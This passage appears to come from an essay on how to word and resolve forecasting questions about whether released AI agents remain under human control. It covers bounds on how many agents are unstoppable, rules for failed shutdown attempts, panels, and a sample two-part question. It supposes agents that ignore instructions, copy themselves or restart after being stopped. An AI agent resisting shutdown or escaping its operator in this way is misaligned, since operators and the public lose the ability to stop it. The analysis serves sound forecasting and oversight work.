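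On Manifold, a forecaster often has to guess what one person will think. The creator of the shutdown question promised to use their "best judgement", and the creator of the virus question wanted evidence that was "compelling (to me)". Suppose the creator of the question about human control has joked in the comments about killer robots. The forecaster might then give a 60 percent chance to the reading on which nobody can stop the agent, 30 percent to the reading about its operator, and 10 percent to the reading about steering. The forecast falls to 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.98, or about 0.22, half what it was before. Alexander is sympathetic to the platforms, which work hard on their rules, and writes that "you just can't specify every possible state of the world beforehand". Disagreement over the meaning of "control" is easier to avoid than most such problems, because people can see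 it coming.

The administrators may also annul the question instead of choosing a reading, and under Metaculus's rules nobody then gets a score. Suppose they would annul this question unless all three readings gave the same answer. If nobody can stop an agent, its operator can't either, and a year with such an agent would almost certainly include an unsteered one. The question would therefore resolve YES under all three readings with a probability of about 0.05. It would resolve NO under all three only if no agent ran unsteered, which has a probability of 0.02. The administrators would annul it the other 93 percent of the time. Forecasts are scored only if the question isn't annulled, so the best number to enter is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.02), or about 0.71, even though the forecaster still thinks there is only a 5 percent chance of an agent that nobody can stop.

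## What can be known when nobody has tried to stop the agent

Even when everyone agrees on what control means, the evidence may not settle whether an agent is under control. The problem is worst for the capacity to stop an agent, because it depends on what would happen if someone tried. Often nobody has tried, which makes it an *untested capacity*, and people can only infer whether it exists.

### What an attempt shows

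If an operator tries to stop an agent and fails, that is evidence that the operator lacked the ability to stop it. If the attempt succeeds, the operator had that ability, at least at that moment. If nobody tries, the agent's continued operation is not evidence either way, because it would keep running whether or not anyone could stop it. Most abdicated agents are probably in this position, since an operator who has stopped steering an agent has little reason to check that the off switch works.

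Knowing how an agent works can partly make up for the lack of any attempt to stop it. Nobody reported trying to stop ChaosGPT, but Auto-GPT quit when its user pressed Ctrl+C, so there is little reason to doubt that the operator could have stopped it. This reasoning depends on an accurate description of the agent, however, and the published accounts of Spore.fun disagree about whether its developers could terminate its agents.

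Attempts to stop an agent also provide less evidence than they seem to. Summer Yue failed to stop her agent from her phone and then succeeded from her computer, so one failure may show only that one method doesn't work. A single success is also weak evidence if the definition requires attempts to succeed at least 95 percent of the time. An operator would need roughly 59 straight successes to be 95 percent confident that the true rate is higher than that, which is more tests than almost anyone will run on a hobby project. With a true rate of exactly 95 percent, the chance of 59 successes in a row would still be about 5 percent (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048).

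### Between 2 and 92 percent

The economist Charles Manski developed a way to work out what incomplete data can show without guessing the missing part. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) traces the formal method to a 1989 paper. The method applies well to released agents.

Here is an invented example. There are 100 released agents. People try to stop 10 of them and fail with 2. For simplicity, suppose that one serious attempt settles whether an agent is stoppable. At least 2 of the 100 agents are then unstoppable. The other 90 could all be stoppable, or none of them could be, so the total lies somewhere between 2 and 92. If *u* is the unknown share of unstoppable agents among the 90, then:

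**share unstoppable = (0.1 × 0.2) + (0.9 × *u*)**

Setting *u* to 0 gives 2 percent, and setting it to 1 gives 92 percent. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, explain that the width of such a range equals the share of cases with missing outcomes, which here is 90 percent. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't narrow the range. With 1,000 agents, 100 attempts and 20 failures, it would still be 2 to 92 percent.

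Twenty percent of the attempts failed, but we can conclude that about 20 percent of all the agents are unstoppable only if we assume the other outcomes are what statisticians call *missing at random*, meaning that whether we observe an outcome has nothing to do with what the outcome is. Manski considers this assumption rarely credible for data that researchers gather by passively observing a population. It is especially doubtful for released agents, because people go after troublesome agents first. An agent may be troublesome because it copies itself or ignores instructions, which would also make it harder to stop. In that case, fewer than 20 percent of the agents nobody has tried to stop are unstoppable. But some agents may escape attention because they are well hidden, and those could be harder to stop than the ones people found. We don't know which effect is larger, so we can't say whether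 20 percent is too high or too low.

Weaker assumptions narrow the range without reducing it to a single number. For election polls, Dominitz and Manski have used an assumption that limits how far nonrespondents can differ from respondents. The equivalent here would be to assume that the failure rate for the untested agents is within 10 percentage points of the rate for the tested ones.

| Assumption about the 90 untested agents | Share of all 100 that are unstoppable |
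|---|---|
| None | 2% to 92% |
| They are no harder to stop than the tested agents | 2% to 20% |
| Their failure rate is between 10% and 30% | 11% to 29% |
| Their failure rate is also 20% | 20% |

Manski calls the tradeoff the Law of Decreasing Credibility, meaning that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. Anyone who reports the bottom row should be able to explain why they believe it.

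A range of 2 to 92 percent is nearly worthless as an estimate of how many agents are unstoppable. The statistician William Cochran helped to propose a similarly cautious treatment of survey data in 1954, but according to Manski, he later thought the resulting figures were too large to be useful. Still, the range shows that a more precise figure would come almost entirely from assumptions. It can also settle a forecasting question about whether *any* agent is unstoppable, since two attempts to stop one failed. If all 10 attempts had succeeded, the range would be 0 to 90 percent and the question would still be open.

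Testing agents chosen at random would help more. Suppose investigators pick 20 of the 90 untested agents this way and ask their operators to stop and restart them. Random selection avoids the bias from people targeting troublesome agents, but only if every operator cooperates. If 15 operators agree and one of them cannot stop their agent, while 5 refuse, between 1 and 6 of the 20 agents are unstoppable. Ignoring sampling error, which could be large in such a small sample, that means between 6.5 and 29 percent of all 100 agents are unstoppable. The whole width of that range comes from the refusals, and operators who suspect that their off switch is broken may be the most likely to refuse.

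### Is steering easier to observe?

Exercised control seems to avoid these difficulties because it concerns what people did, not what would have happened. An operator's messages to an agent would show whether the operator corrected it, but outsiders rarely see those messages, and MJ Rathbun's full logs have never been public.

Suppose the operators of 25 out of 100 agents publish complete logs, and 15 of these logs show no correction. Without further assumptions, between 15 and 90 percent of the agents ran unsteered, because any number of the other 75 may have done so. Operators who publish logs are probably more careful than most, so their logs are a biased sample. If the other 75 agents went uncorrected at least as often, the range would be 60 to 90 percent.

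An operator's account can't reliably replace evidence from an attempt to stop the agent, because what the operator wants to say depends on who is asking. An operator who denies ordering an attack may still tell a regulator that they checked on the agent every day.

Still, whether an agent is out of control is harder to resolve if control means the capacity to steer it than if it means actually steering it. Somebody knows, or once knew, whether they corrected an agent, and a court could order them to hand over the logs. No such record exists for an attempt that never took place. Even a clairvoyant who could see everything that would ever happen, including whether anyone steered the agent, might not know whether it would have halted if someone had tried to stop it.

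### Drafting the clauses

Careful wording can settle how to resolve the question when nobody knows what would have happened. The easiest way to find weaknesses in a clause is to try it on a real agent.

A resolver could hardly ever confirm a clause such as "no human can stop the agent", because that would take evidence about everyone who might have tried. Naming the operator makes the clause testable. The clause should also say whether the operator may ask for help. Otherwise the question could resolve YES because the operator lost a password, even if the hosting company would shut down the server on request.

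The phrase "within a reasonable time and at a reasonable cost" leaves people to argue about what "reasonable" means, so both limits need figures. A few days seems right for a question about agents that nobody can get rid of, but it would be far too long for one about agents that act too fast for their operators. The cost limit also needs a separate rule about harm to other people.

If the clause says the agent must "escape" its operator, someone will object that an agent can't escape from a person who let it go. The criteria should therefore say whether deliberate release counts and, separately, whether it counts when an operator destroys the off switch on purpose. A question about whether AI can defeat people who are trying to contain it should exclude the second case, but a question about whether the public faces agents that their operators can't stop should include it.

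The criteria must also specify how the question resolves if nobody tried to stop an agent. Otherwise, a failed attempt could resolve it YES but nothing could resolve it NO, because nobody could show that every untested agent was stoppable. Metaculus warns against questions whose only realistic outcomes are YES and annulment. Since annulled questions aren't scored, every forecaster should then enter a number close to 100 percent. Resolving the question NO if nobody tried solves this, although people may misread the NO as proof that every agent was under control. Metaculus sometimes accepts questions that are tilted toward NO, as long as there is a clear way for them to resolve either YES or NO.

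A forecasting question's title has to match its resolution rule. If the question resolves NO whenever nobody tries to stop the agent, "Will an operator try and fail to stop an AI agent?" is an accurate title, while "Will an AI agent become unstoppable?" is misleading. Metaculus asks for this kind of match in its question-writing guidelines, and also discourages questions that would give someone a reason to do harm if the stakes were high enough. A trader with enough money on YES could release an agent with no off switch, so the criteria should exclude agents that someone built to influence the result.

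### Failed attempts, expert judgment or two questions

The simplest option is to require a documented failed attempt to stop the agent. This keeps the question manageable to resolve. Metaculus normally rejects questions that would take its administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve, and ordinary questions already come close to that limit. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), an expert carefully resolved 100 questions about news, politics and business, taking 13 minutes on each on average. Establishing what would have happened if anyone had tried to stop an agent on someone else's server would take much longer.

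But such a question measures both whether an operator is unable to stop an agent and whether a failed attempt becomes public. If there is a 30 percent chance that some operator will be unable to stop an agent, and a 40 percent chance that this operator will try and the failure will become public, the forecast should be 0.30 × 0.40 = 12 percent. A reader who takes 12 percent as the chance that such an agent exists will underestimate that chance by a factor of 2.5.

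Requiring a documented failed attempt to stop the agent also misses the agents that are most clearly beyond their operators' power. An operator who deliberately destroys the only key knows that an attempt would fail, so has no reason to try. There may therefore never be a documented failure, even when the operator publicly announces that the key is gone.

Expert judgment can cover these cases. The forecaster Nuño Sempere published *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list commissioned by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Many of its questions rely on a "resolution council", a panel that would judge the answer when there is no other source for it. One question is about a score on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for how well AI models withstand inputs designed to fool them. It resolves when someone builds a model that "could in fact achieve this", even if the model never appears on the leaderboard.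 A council could similarly judge whether an attempt to stop an agent would have worked.

The list also points to a weakness in this approach. A council could resolve the list's question about the risk of extinction from AI models of various sizes, but according to a note, this would partly defeat the purpose because the council wouldn't necessarily know more than the forecasters. A council that has read the same news stories about an untested agent as everyone else has the same problem. It needs more to go on, such as the agent's code, the hosting company's records or the right to ask for a test.

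A council that is still unsure could resolve the question to a probability, as the list suggests for a question about whether an AI has persuaded someone to commit a crime. If the council settled on 30 percent, forecasters who had entered about 30 percent would score best. This avoids false certainty, but only some platforms allow it, and forecasters would be predicting what a few people will think. The council should at least be in place before the question opens. In the cultured-meat bet that Rethink Priorities describes, the two sides turned to an arbiter only after each had a stake in who was chosen.

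An AI resolver would be cheaper than a council, and Bosse and colleagues estimate that theirs was right about 95 percent of the time. But one of the models they used tended to accept search-result snippets at face value, without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. Anyone resolving a question about Truth Terminal that way could easily have concluded that nobody was supervising it. The expert who checked the 100 questions thought 3 should be annulled, all because the necessary data were unavailable. Data will be missing much more often for questions about abdicated agents.

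The third option is to split the question in two. The first question would be whether a particular agent's operator will try to stop it this year, and the second would be whether such an attempt would fail. Metaculus has a format for this, called a conditional pair, and annuls the second question if the operator doesn't try. A forecaster who thinks an attempt is 40 percent likely, and 20 percent likely to fail if made, can enter both numbers instead of multiplying them into an uninformative 8 percent.

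This doesn't work for released agents in general, because operators stop agents all the time and the first answer would always be yes. The second answer would still apply only to the agents that somebody tried to stop, as in the example of the 100 agents. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (Sempere, 2023) describes a further difficulty with asking what would happen if nobody intervened. A high forecast may lead people to reduce the risk, and then nobody can resolve the question.

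For agents in general, it makes more sense to split the question by the evidence available. One part would cover failed attempts to stop an agent, and the other would let a council judge agents that nobody has tried to stop. Sempere likes using several overlapping questions when a concept is too vague for any one of them, although they take more work to write and can be dull to forecast. If the two parts had different answers, readers would see that the evidence was mixed, which a single verdict would hide.

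### Which version is worth asking

A question can be easy to resolve even if people learn very little from the answer. McCaslin and colleagues rated forecasting questions by their *value of information*, meaning how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their estimate of something more important, in this case the risk of human extinction from AI. An answer that would change the estimate a lot adds little to a question's value if that answer is very unlikely.

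Asking whether any agent will run unsteered has a serious weakness, because the likely answer reveals little about the risk of a major accident. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a major accident involving a released agent in the next ten years, and is 98 percent sure that some agent will run unsteered next year. A NO would cut the accident estimate to 2 percent, but the expected YES would raise it only to about 10.2 percent. A second question is whether there will be a documented failure to stop an agent. Suppose the chance of one is 12 percent, and that it would raise the accident estimate to 24 percent. Without one, the estimate would fall to about 8.1 percent. The average squared change in the estimate is about 0.00013 for the first question and 0.0027 for the second, so the second is about 20 times as informative by this measure.

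A little evidence suggests that questions about stopping AI are informative in practice. McCaslin and colleagues' question about developers trying to disable a power-seeking AI scored 1.59 percent of the maximum possible value of information, while the best of ten popular questions from existing platforms scored 0.28 percent. But only eight superforecasters provided the ratings, most questions of this kind are about the distant future, and a question about a hobbyist's agent might do much worse. Even good questions have modest effects. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*, from the same institute, looked for questions that would bring people who disagree about AI risk closer together. One of the best was expected to close about 5 percent of the gap by 2030, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

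### A sample question

This draft combines a question about documented failures with a question for a council, here called the panel. The figures are judgment calls, and someone with a different purpose could reasonably change them.

This forecasting question has two parts. Part A is whether an operator will try and fail to stop a released AI agent in 2027, and Part B is whether a panel will find that an operator who didn't try in 2027 would have failed. A released AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, and which has run outside a test environment for at least 48 hours without a human approving or correcting its steps. It counts whether or not the operator gave up the means of stopping it on purpose, but not if someone built or ran it to influence this question. The operator is the people or organizations that started the agent or hold its accounts,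 keys or hosting contract, acting together. If they have died or dissolved, their heirs or successors take their place, and if there are none, Part B treats the operator as unable to stop the agent. The operator may spend up to $50,000 and ask hosting companies and other suppliers for help, but doesn't have to break the law or endanger anyone. An attempt fails if at least one copy of the agent is still running 72 hours after the attempt begins, or if a copy restarts within 30 days without a person restarting it. Part A resolves YES if a failed attempt that began in 2027 is documented publicly by March 1, 2028, in a hosting company's statement, a court document, or logs that an independent expert has checked. The operator's word alone isn't enough. Otherwise Part A resolves NO, which doesn't imply that every operator could have stopped their agent. For Part B, the platform names a panel of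 three people before the question opens, forecasters may nominate agents until January 31, 2028, and the panel examines the five strongest cases. Part B resolves YES if at least two members conclude that, for one of these agents, an attempt at some time in 2027 would have had at least a 90 percent chance of failing. Otherwise it resolves NO, even if the reason is a lack of evidence.

Suppose the same question had covered February 2026, with its dates moved to match. MJ Rathbun ran for 59 hours without a break, so it would qualify as a released agent if its operator's account is accurate. If the minimum had been a week, forecasters could have argued about whether it ran long enough. The operator reportedly deleted it, and nobody has reported an earlier attempt that failed, so Part A would resolve NO. Part B would also resolve NO, because it covers only operators who didn't try to stop their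 agent. Letting the agent run for six days after the attack, however negligent, would not change either answer.

TEE_HEE, the pet rock agent, is a better test of the clauses. Its makers deliberately locked themselves out of its accounts for a week, but that doesn't exclude it, because the criteria allow for operators who gave up control on purpose. There is no report that they tried to halt it that week, so Part A resolves NO by default. Part B also resolves NO, because the panel would find that the makers had kept the machine and had said they could shut it down.

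The answer to Part B would be less obvious if the makers had rented a server and destroyed their login. Part B would still resolve NO if the hosting company would have shut the server down within 72 hours, because the clause lets the makers ask for help. It would resolve YES if they had rented the server anonymously and kept no proof that it was theirs, and if the panel was convinced that the company would have refused to act. Part A would resolve NO in all these cases unless the makers later tried to stop the agent.
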